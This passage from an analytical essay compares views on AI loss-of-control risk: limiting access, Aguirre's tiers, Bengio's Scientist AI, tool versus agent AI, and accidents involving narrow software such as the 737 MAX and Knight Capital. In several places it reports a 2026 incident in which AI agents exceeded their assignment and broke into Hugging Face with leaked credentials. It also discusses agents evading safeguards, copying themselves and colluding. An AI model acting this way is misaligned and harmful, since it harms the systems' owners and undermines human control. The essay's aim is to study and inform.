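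The water utility could have an accident of this kind too. It has three pumps that each move 300 cubic metres an hour, and the town uses 200 an hour at night. The scheduler calculates that running all three through the six hours of cheap electricity will add 4,200 cubic metres to the reservoir. But a maintenance crew has taken one pump out of service, and the scheduler receives no signal of this. The other two pumps add only 2,400, so the town starts the day with 1,800 cubic metres less than planned. No equipment has failed, and the scheduler has the right goal. A signal showing which pumps are available would have prevented the shortfall, but a more capable model with the same information would probably have made the same mistake.

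Leveson locates danger in the relation between a controller and the process it controls, not in the controller's intelligence, which supports the granted-control view. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly argue that limited systems can create difficult control problems when people deploy them widely enough or connect them to consequential decisions. But Leveson's account also shows that withholding access isn't always safe. Failing to start a pump can be as dangerous as starting one at the wrong time, so a scheduler with too few permissions could also cause a shortage. Past accidents with narrow controllers are a better test of how much this matters than a hypothetical utility.

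### Whether permissions hold

Limits on access protect people only if the system can't get around them. OpenAI's agents got around theirs when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Stix and colleagues concede that much more advanced systems might get around their framework's restrictions in ways nobody can yet foresee. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the claim that control without alignment is sufficient.

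Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* makes the objection with a parable. It answers the blogger Nicholas Decker, who compares AI safety to aviation safety, where engineers test, build in redundancy, monitor and fix particular problems. In the parable, demons enslave Decker. They are mostly less intelligent than he is and so slow that a minute of his work takes them hours. They plan to copy him and his friends until the humans outnumber them by 1,000 to one, and to give the humans super-strength and access to the source of the demons' own power. Punishing mistakes has worked so far but would be a poor defence after that. The parable is a good reply to anyone who expects today's safeguards to scale automatically, but a weaker one to people who want to restrict access, because the demons' plan includes handing over the strength and access they would withhold.

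In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and they think known control methods would have prevented the July break-in. They don't think decades-old security methods will be enough for future agents, though, and they expect control to keep pace only if companies and governments invest in it.

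Defenders can also restrict access to their own systems, without help from an AI developer. *Agentic AI can be given access to digital public infrastructure only after they pass a security check*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Mint, points out that the agents found leaked credentials in an online archive while looking for something else. After the attack, Hugging Face replaced every access token, rebuilt the compromised clusters and stopped its software containers from reading the credentials of the machines they ran on. But relying on defenders changes the original argument, in which one organisation decides what its own system can reach. If an agent can use any badly secured account on the internet, everyone with such an account is in effect granting it access.

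### Whether operators will keep access narrow

Because restrictions make an agent less useful, Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into riskier settings with broader access, and they doubt that their framework will be enough in the longer run. According to *AI agents need tighter access controls, say leaders* (Tarre, 2026), security leaders warn that organisations are already giving agents broad authority in production systems without clear guardrails, though security vendors have an interest in saying so. Competition also affects the companies that build the models. The New Indian Express's *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, now has five days to test models before release, down from five weeks.

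Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the 2025 essay that industries have often raced to the bottom on safety and that regulation has stopped them. The steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries did this until regulators made companies bear the cost of unsafe practices. Self-driving cars were their modern example. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compared, led the market, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. They gave social media as a counterexample, because social harms are hard to attribute to a particular product and regulators acted slowly.

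By that reasoning, competition should be least dangerous where people can trace harm quickly. Residents who lose their water know whom to blame, so the pump scheduler resembles the cars more than social media. If an agent copies customer records to the wrong place, the error might go unnoticed for months. The reply also doesn't cover armed forces, because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and strategic pressure to widen access may be strongest there.

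The incidents of summer 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise parts of their position. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic control precautions, which concedes much of the point about competition. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single domain such as hacking, and paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are building and evaluating a model. Their 2025 guide had said that risks are realised when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, yet the July agents were still in testing. A test environment with a route to the internet gives a model real access. The Apollo framework accounts better for risks during testing because it already listed AI research as a high-stakes context.

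Kapoor and Narayanan still think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment. They also think the agents' behaviour supports their belief that problems appear gradually, because it became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. That evidence is selective, since it would not include agents that hid their traces well. Kapoor and Narayanan no longer rely on companies to take precautions unprompted. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies are run.

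## The view that the danger lies in the combination

Some researchers think the worst outcomes require a system that combines several dangerous properties, such as general capability and control that people have given it. A chatbot that can plan a cyberattack still needs somebody to carry it out, and a pump controller can only run pumps. If these researchers are right, people can keep most of the benefits of AI by making sure every powerful system lacks at least one of the dangerous properties. Narayanan and Kapoor would withhold power from capable systems, while people who hold the combination view would also accept limits on how general a system is or whether it pursues goals.

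### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is how he reads the letters of AGI. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is the range of tasks a system can handle and its ability to adapt to new ones, and intelligence is competence at those tasks. When the essay appeared in March 2025, only people had high levels of all three.

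Like Ngo, Aguirre argues that general systems are harder to predict than narrow ones. Autonomy adds danger because nobody checks each action, and intelligence makes the actions more likely to succeed. Aguirre also fears that a system that is general, autonomous and intelligent could replace people wholesale, so companies and governments would let it make their decisions without any hacking or deception. Better alignment would not remove all of these risks, since a perfectly obedient system could still concentrate power in a few hands or provoke a war between states that fear falling behind.

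Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for systems that don't combine autonomy, generality and high capability. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, a small language model is general but weak and passive, and AlphaGo plays one game extremely well. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier than those with one, and Aguirre expects them to need a great deal of management. Tools can still hurt people, as a chainsaw can, but Aguirre thinks people can govern these risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies.

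### The limits Aguirre proposes

Aguirre would sort systems into five tiers. From tier 1 upwards, developers may need a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
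| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either limit on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The limits that define tier 4 are 10^27 calculations for training a model and 10^20 calculations per second for running it. The training limit is ten times California's threshold for a frontier model, and no developer had reached it when Aguirre wrote. Aguirre estimates that a language model needs 10^15 to 10^16 calculations per second to process text as fast as a person, but that OpenAI's o3 needed about 10^20 to solve certain visual puzzles at human speed. The speed limit would therefore let a system like o3 reason about as fast as a person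 on such puzzles, but not much faster.

Aguirre chose computation because governments can measure it. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, which could carry hardware locks that stop them from working without a renewed licence. But computation is a poor long-term measure of capability. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, a model that needs 10^27 calculations today would need about 6 × 10^25 in three years (10^27 ÷ 2.5^3), so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

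New regulation also takes years, so Aguirre would change liability law first. A developer whose system combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody can prove the developer was careless. Developers of narrow, weak or passive systems could claim a "safe harbour" and stay under the ordinary rules. Kapoor and Narayanan now want clearer liability for AI companies too, but Aguirre would make the severity of liability depend on the kind of system.

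The three properties do not include what a system has access to. A trading bot and a program that runs a regional power grid both count as strongly autonomous, although a grid failure could do far more damage. The tiers account for this only partly, through tier 1's condition about "risk and use". In a footnote, Aguirre adds that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The same reasoning could apply to the grid program. If regulators made many such exceptions, they would increasingly be judging systems by the damage they can do.

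### An AI that answers questions and doesn't act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a dangerous agent needs affordances (the means to act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one state of the world to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three properties should prevent most loss-of-control risks. They propose building AI that does not pursue goals, and would also restrict a second property in case one restriction fails.

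The proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities. One part, the world model, produces theories that could explain the available data. The other part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. To do this, it approximates a weighted average of the theories' predictions. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well, and its weight falls exponentially with the length of its description.

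An invented example shows why the averaging matters. An agent at a water utility proposes to close a valve, and two theories fit the utility's records. The first, with a weight of 0.8, is that the valve feeds an unused pipe, so closing it has a 1% chance of causing harm. The second, with a weight of 0.2, is that it feeds a hospital, so closing it has a 40% chance of causing harm. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.088, or 8.8%. If the utility blocks any action with a risk above 2%, the valve stays open. A system that used only the likelier theory would have reported 1% and let the agent close it.

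Bengio and colleagues intend the Scientist AI to act as a guardrail of this kind for agents that other people build, and also to help human scientists. They note that the guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. They also want the Scientist AI to separate what people say from what is true, so it would treat a sentence on a web page as evidence that somebody wrote it. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it can pick up human motives along with human knowledge, and developers then train it further on what human raters like.

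Forecasts can also change what they predict, as when a confident election forecast affects who votes. To avoid this, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. Such an answer would be less useful when the user needs to know the effect of the forecast.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm behind its guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, and training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. In a much simplified version, if a disaster required 20 particular errors, and each arose independently one time in ten, all 20 would occur together once in 10^20 cases. This reasoning fails if the errors share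 a cause, so the argument depends heavily on whether developers can keep the consequences of answers from influencing training.

The theorem does not cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that labels each source as a fact or as somebody's claim, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The proposal offers an argument that such a system could be safe, but doesn't yet show that one would perform as well as ordinary models.

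The larger difficulty is that users could restore the missing property. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, have other software carry out the answers, and feed the results back in. Today's coding agents run on essentially the same loop. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but they say that technical measures need support from law and international treaties. The 2026 paper puts agency in separate code that people can audit, and states that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent.

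### Whether tools stay tools

People argued about this long before language models could act. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute, which worked on the danger of superintelligent AI. One of his objections was that the institute seemed to assume an AGI would have to be an agent.

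Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the two steps, Karnofsky thought they could run even an AGI as a tool, with no goals and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect, or use a small set of approved actions to collect it.

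Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not be content with tools, because agents are better. One reason is speed. If a person's review takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, automating everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm in which human oversight causes half the delay can at most double its speed, so a rival that removes the person will win. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human judgement was valuable at first, but by about 2007, according to Branwen, the humans were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including misclicks.

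Branwen's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a seal fails, to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures takes on the order of 100 tests. Always testing the midpoint of the remaining range takes seven, because each test halves the range and 2^7 is 128. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

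This second argument is weaker than the argument from speed. Choosing actions during training may well make a model more intelligent, but that does not mean the finished model needs an administrator account. AlphaGo acted inside a simulated game, and the laboratory's program needs control of one test bench. Karnofsky's approved set of data-collecting actions would allow some of the same gains. The argument from speed is harder to answer because it applies to the finished product and to the task a company buys it for.

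Branwen also doubted that a tool is safe just because people carry out its suggestions. Drivers follow Google Maps, so the software already redirects traffic, sometimes in ways that worsen congestion. A person who trusts the suggestions will eventually stop checking them, and the tool then has much the same effect on the world as an agent.

Karnofsky had considered the possibility that competition would push people to build agents. He argued that anyone who gave an AGI the power to act before being sure of its behaviour would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", so the solution was to take security measures against such people. This answer fits a reckless team racing for power better than it fits thousands of ordinary businesses that each save a little time by skipping a review.

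### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way to get general abilities without a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, treats AI systems as products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks. The argument, summarised in Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), is that research and development is itself a collection of tasks, and that as developers automate them, AI speeds up the development of more AI. Eventually, Drexler argues, the whole system can produce a new service for any task people want done. Drexler concludes that this ability to develop services is general intelligence, even if no single service has it.

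Suppose a city needs a bus timetable for a festival. One service collects passenger counts, another trains a forecasting model, a third tests the forecasts, and a fourth drafts a timetable for a planner to approve. Each has a limited task and limited access, and stops when it finishes. For a concert the following month, the city could order a different set of services. Drexler does not exclude agents, but EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his report as calling them a class of products "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress".

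Aguirre recommends a similar design, in which several components work together in ways that people can follow and only the whole is both general and highly capable. The design is weakest where the components connect. If the city lets the fourth service publish its timetables, order buses and commission further services, the combined system starts to look like the agent it was meant to replace. Each approval that prevents this takes time, so Branwen's argument from speed applies here too. Bengio and colleagues add that narrow agents could collude with one another.

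### What the spread of agents shows

Aguirre reports that leading companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent" by early that year. In Stein's data, tools for taking action made up most downloads by February 2026.

Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from acting. A developer could easily make the program around a coding agent's model display each command instead of running it. But Karnofsky also expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, and developers have been moving toward agents instead. Letting an agent run its own commands is convenient, which is reason enough even for developers who are neither greedy nor reckless.

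Branwen's economic prediction has done best. However, agents have spread unevenly, and most of the downloads that Stein counted were for software development. A programmer can often test code and reverse a bad change, so letting an agent act is less risky there than in a power grid, where a mistake can't be undone. Branwen had said that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes might slow the adoption of agents in some fields. The download figures are little evidence of whether agency makes systems more intelligent, because they don't measure ability.

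The evidence for Drexler's model is mixed. Companies sell agents as services for particular jobs, and most agents stop when the job is done. But these services mostly run on a few general-purpose models deployed narrowly, whereas Drexler's bounded services would themselves have had limited capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond a bounded assignment and attacked Hugging Face.

The spread of agents does not refute Aguirre or Bengio and colleagues, because they were proposing a change of course, but it does make that change harder. The guardrail is the part of the Scientist AI plan that best fits present conditions, because it can work alongside agents that companies have already deployed.

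### Adding and multiplying the risks

People who agree that the combination matters can still disagree about how the properties combine. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. Access here means how much damage a system could do through what it controls, so the grid controller scores higher than an agent with administrator rights on one company's servers.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Access | Sum | Product |
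|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.008 |
| Driver-assistance system | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.016 |
| Grid controller | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.090 |
| Coding agent with administrator rights | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.240 |

Adding ranks the grid controller first, then the coding agent, the chatbot and the driver-assistance system. Multiplying ranks the coding agent first, then the grid controller, the driver-assistance system and the chatbot.

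Adding the scores assumes that each property's contribution to risk doesn't depend on the others, so a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. That is why the chatbot ranks above a system that can crash a car. Multiplying assumes that the properties amplify one another and that a system without one of them poses no risk. Bengio and colleagues make a similar claim, that removing one property is enough to prevent most loss-of-control risks. If the company cut the coding agent's access from 0.5 to 0.05, its product would fall to 0.024, below the grid controller's. Its sum would fall only to 1.45, leaving it in second place. But multiplying also gives a score of zero to a program with no generality, even if it controls the gates of a dam.

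Aguirre's tiers in effect use a third rule, counting the properties that pass a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and access replaces intelligence as one of Aguirre's properties, the coding agent passes on three properties, the grid controller on two, the chatbot on one and the driver-assistance system on none. The same scores therefore produce a third ranking. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the scores, because if the coding agent scored 0.7 for access, it would come first under all three rules.

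Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access in one universal formula, because different kinds of disaster depend on different properties. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack supplies the autonomy, so the chatbot's low autonomy score does not rule out that danger. A grid controller can cause a blackout without being general. An engineer ranking these systems by accident risk could reasonably ignore generality and multiply only autonomy and access, which gives the grid controller 0.9 and the coding agent 0.3. Multiplying all three makes more sense for the risk that a system escapes human control by its own efforts, because it would need some of each property to do so.

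## How much harm narrow automated systems have done

Narrow software has already caused serious accidents, as we would expect if autonomy and access are enough to cause one. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software caused two Boeing 737 MAX airliners to crash. In 2012, an order-routing program cost the US broker Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. In 2024, an update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers. Official investigators or the companies themselves traced each failure step by step, so readers can check the claim that a narrow system can do harm only through what it controls.

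None of these failures involved machine learning. Boeing's and Knight's programs followed rules that people had written. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that its product contains machine-learning models, but that the part that failed was separate from them. The three cases are therefore good evidence of what happens when software with real control goes wrong, but poor evidence of how often AI goes wrong. Self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, are better evidence of that, and some crash much less than human drivers do.

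### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall, these engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle pushes the nose up or down, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

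MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, rose above a threshold. The plane had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. Both accidents followed from that choice:

1. The sensor sent a false high reading. On Lion Air Flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and nobody caught the error when mechanics installed it.
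2. MCAS pushed the nose down. At its normal rate of 0.27 degrees per second, a full command took about nine seconds.
3. The pilots pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which overrode MCAS and moved the stabiliser back. Releasing the switches reset MCAS. The false reading had not changed, so five seconds later it pushed the nose down again.
4. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it already was. If the pilots undid only one degree of each 2.5-degree movement, three commands would leave the stabiliser 4.5 degrees out of position. Eventually the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

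Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated system on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushes the nose down. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports four MCAS activations on the Ethiopian flight. The Ethiopian investigators blamed repeated MCAS commands based on a false reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board doesn't dispute that false values made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, but it disputes their account of why the sensor failed. It found that the sensor's vane had broken off, most likely after hitting a bird.

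Pilots were supposed to step in if MCAS malfunctioned. Two switches on the centre console disabled it completely, and on the evening before the Lion Air crash a different crew had used them on the same plane, with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely. The crew on the next flight did not use them. The Indonesian investigators listed several reasons, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. The flight manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS. The warning that the two sensors disagreed did not appear because Boeing had not enabled it correctly. The earlier crew's log entry did not mention that they had used the switches. The pilots on the crash flight also had to deal with several alerts and frequent radio calls at once.

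Boeing had evidence that this fallback was weak. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about the test.

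After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure but let the planes keep flying. It grounded them three days after the Ethiopian crash and allowed them back in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and ignore them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The new version can act only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The last two changes limit what the software can do, much like the reservoir limits in the water utility's pump controller, and they work even if the sensor data is wrong.

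### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router, split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges, trading in Knight's name without a person approving each trade. On 1 August 2012 the router lost the firm more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

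The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's on/off setting. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

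When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders arrived with the setting switched on, and the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent orders for 100 at a time, it should have stopped after ten orders. Instead it kept going, and Knight itself owned the extra shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

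From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Employees generally didn't read messages of that type. After the market opened, senior staff could see a very large position building up in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but no automatic control enforced it, and the monitoring tool didn't display the limit or an alarm.

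Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. The losses grew until Knight stopped the orders.

Power Peg was simple software, and nobody needed to understand it to limit the damage. If the loss built up evenly, it grew by about $10 million a minute, so a circuit breaker that cut the router's connection after one minute would have saved Knight about $450 million. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A rule already required brokers to have such controls, but it hadn't ensured that Knight had them. The firm later paid $12 million to settle charges that it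 had broken the rule (SEC, 2013).

Knight's trading also harmed some other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading, so other investors paid or received the wrong price. Some lost money and others gained, and Knight bore most of the net cost.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that detects and blocks attacks on its customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and loads early during startup so that malicious software can't start first. A crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas the rest of the computer usually keeps running when an ordinary program crashes.

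To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike regularly sends these computers new detection rules as data files, without changing the program. In February 2024 it introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The mismatch did no harm at first, because every early rule accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that did use the last field. It had designed its checking tool on the assumption that all 21 values would be available, so the tool approved the rule. On customers' machines, the program tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

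More than 8 million Windows computers repeatedly crashed and restarted, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that couldn't repair computers that crashed every time they started, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. The number of working installations didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they don't use that file, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains.

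The outage is a problem for the claim that a narrow system can do harm only through what it controls. The security software did not control aircraft or operating theatres, but it controlled the computers that airlines and hospitals ran on. Gulf News notes that the breadth of the disruption showed how much key computing services depend on a few providers. The claim is still strictly true, since every effect passed through a Windows computer, but it is much less reassuring when nobody has a complete list of what depends on those computers.

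CrowdStrike had sent the file to all of its customers at once. It now releases each rule to a small group first, watches for problems, then widens the release in stages. If it had started with 1% of the 8 million computers, about 80,000 would have crashed. But a staged release only works if the fault shows up during the early stages. Knight had installed its new code in stages over several days, and the missing copy on the eighth server caused no problems until customers began using the new service on 1 August.

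### Machine-learned driving

Self-driving cars use machine learning to recognise people, vehicles and other objects, and to predict where they will go. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept changing how it classified her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each time, it disregarded her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

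Misclassifying a person is a typical machine-learning error, but several human decisions allowed this one to become fatal. Uber had turned off the car's factory emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had programmed that software to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The last safeguard was a human safety driver, who was looking at a phone. As with MCAS, the designers had relied on a person to notice a rare failure within seconds.

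More recent data from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is much more favourable. By June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas of the United States. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, regardless of fault. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, a difference of 55, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, or roughly 78 instead of 435.

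The advantage also holds for people outside the car. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which a traffic-safety journal accepted, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

These figures come from Waymo itself, and *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The comparison with human drivers is least certain for the rarest outcomes. Waymo (2026) estimated that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its cars had covered in Atlanta. If such crashes happen at random, an average driver would have none over that distance about 30% of the time (e^−1.2), so even a perfect record there would prove little. Deaths are even harder to compare,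 because US roads see a little more than one per 100 million miles, and average traffic would have caused only about three over Waymo's entire distance. The evidence is therefore strong for injuries but not yet for deaths.

Tesla's crash data is harder to interpret. Most Teslas that steer themselves still require a driver to supervise, so their crash rate measures the person and the software together. Drivers may also use the software mainly where driving is easy. If people had one crash per million miles on motorways and three in cities, and drove equal distances on each, their average would be two. Software exactly as safe as a person but used only on motorways would then appear to halve the crash rate. Waymo's comparison mostly avoids these problems because its cars have no human driver and its benchmarks come from the places where they operate.

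Any assessment of narrow AI in control of machines should count the crashes it prevents. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, human drivers in place of its cars would have had dozens more serious crashes, so withholding control from software isn't always safer. But a system with a good average record can still have a rare fault that affects the whole fleet. The 737 MAX, for example, carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash.

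### What determined the size of the harm

The cases differ less in how clever the software was than in how people had deployed it.

| Case | Copies | Speed | Links to other systems | Fallback | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 387 aircraft by March 2019, of which two crashed | Minutes | None between aircraft | Pilots who knew little about MCAS | 346 deaths |
| Knight Capital | One faulty server, later eight | About 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes | Stock exchanges | No automatic stop | Over $460 million |
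| CrowdStrike | More than 8 million computers | All within 78 minutes | Airlines, hospitals, banks and others | Repair by hand | Widespread outages, mostly over within ten days |
| Uber test car | One car | 5.6 seconds | None | A distracted safety driver | One death |

The number of copies matters most when something makes them all fail together. Every 737 MAX had the same design flaw, but it became dangerous only when a plane's sensor failed, and sensors fail on different planes at different times. The computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage also shared a flaw, but they received the file that triggered it within minutes of each other.

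Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any month. If they fail independently, about one fails each month, and people can withdraw the rest after the first accident. If they share a trigger that occurs in one month out of 1,000, the average number of failures is the same, but all 1,000 fail at once, with no earlier accident to warn people. The danger of one general-purpose model spreading its faults everywhere therefore depends partly on what triggers them. A shared fault is far more dangerous if a single update or a widely copied piece of text can set it off.

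Whether a person is a realistic fallback depends on how much time they have to step in. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, which would have been plenty with a stop button and a clear rule for using it. The safety driver in Tempe had about five seconds and needed to be watching the road already, so a person is a poor fallback there.

The two Lion Air crews are the best evidence that a fallback matters. The main difference between the first flight, which landed safely, and the second, which crashed the next morning, was that the first crew used the cut-out switches. The FAA concluded from the first flight that an average crew could work out the problem and correct it with existing procedures, which in hindsight relied too heavily on a single success.

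### How far the evidence applies to AI

A tailplane moves the same way whether a written rule or a neural network produced the command, so the tolls in these cases are a reasonable guide to what an AI system with the same control could do by mistake. They also show that software can cause such harm without general capability, deception or goals of its own.

The causes are less similar. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike's engineers developed a check that would catch any other rule type with a mismatched number of fields. A neural network usually has no single line that engineers can correct, and retraining it to fix one mistake can introduce others. An AI fault could therefore take longer to find and remove, so people would have to rely more on fallbacks in the meantime. A learned system might cope with unfamiliar situations better than a fixed rule, but this would have helped little with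 MCAS, where comparing two sensors was enough to catch the error.

The cases also can't show how often automated control fails, because people study disasters in detail and rarely investigate the millions of flights, trades and updates that go well. Waymo's mileage does provide a rate, but only for one careful company on roads it has chosen.

The most important difference may be that none of this software could change the conditions that limited its harm. MCAS couldn't disable the cut-out switches, and Knight's router couldn't reconnect itself after the firm stopped it. A capable agent with broad access might copy itself, find new connections or turn off a safeguard. People who see general capability as the main danger can therefore accept the accident record and still argue that general-purpose systems pose a harder problem.

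### Whether any case could have become a catastrophe

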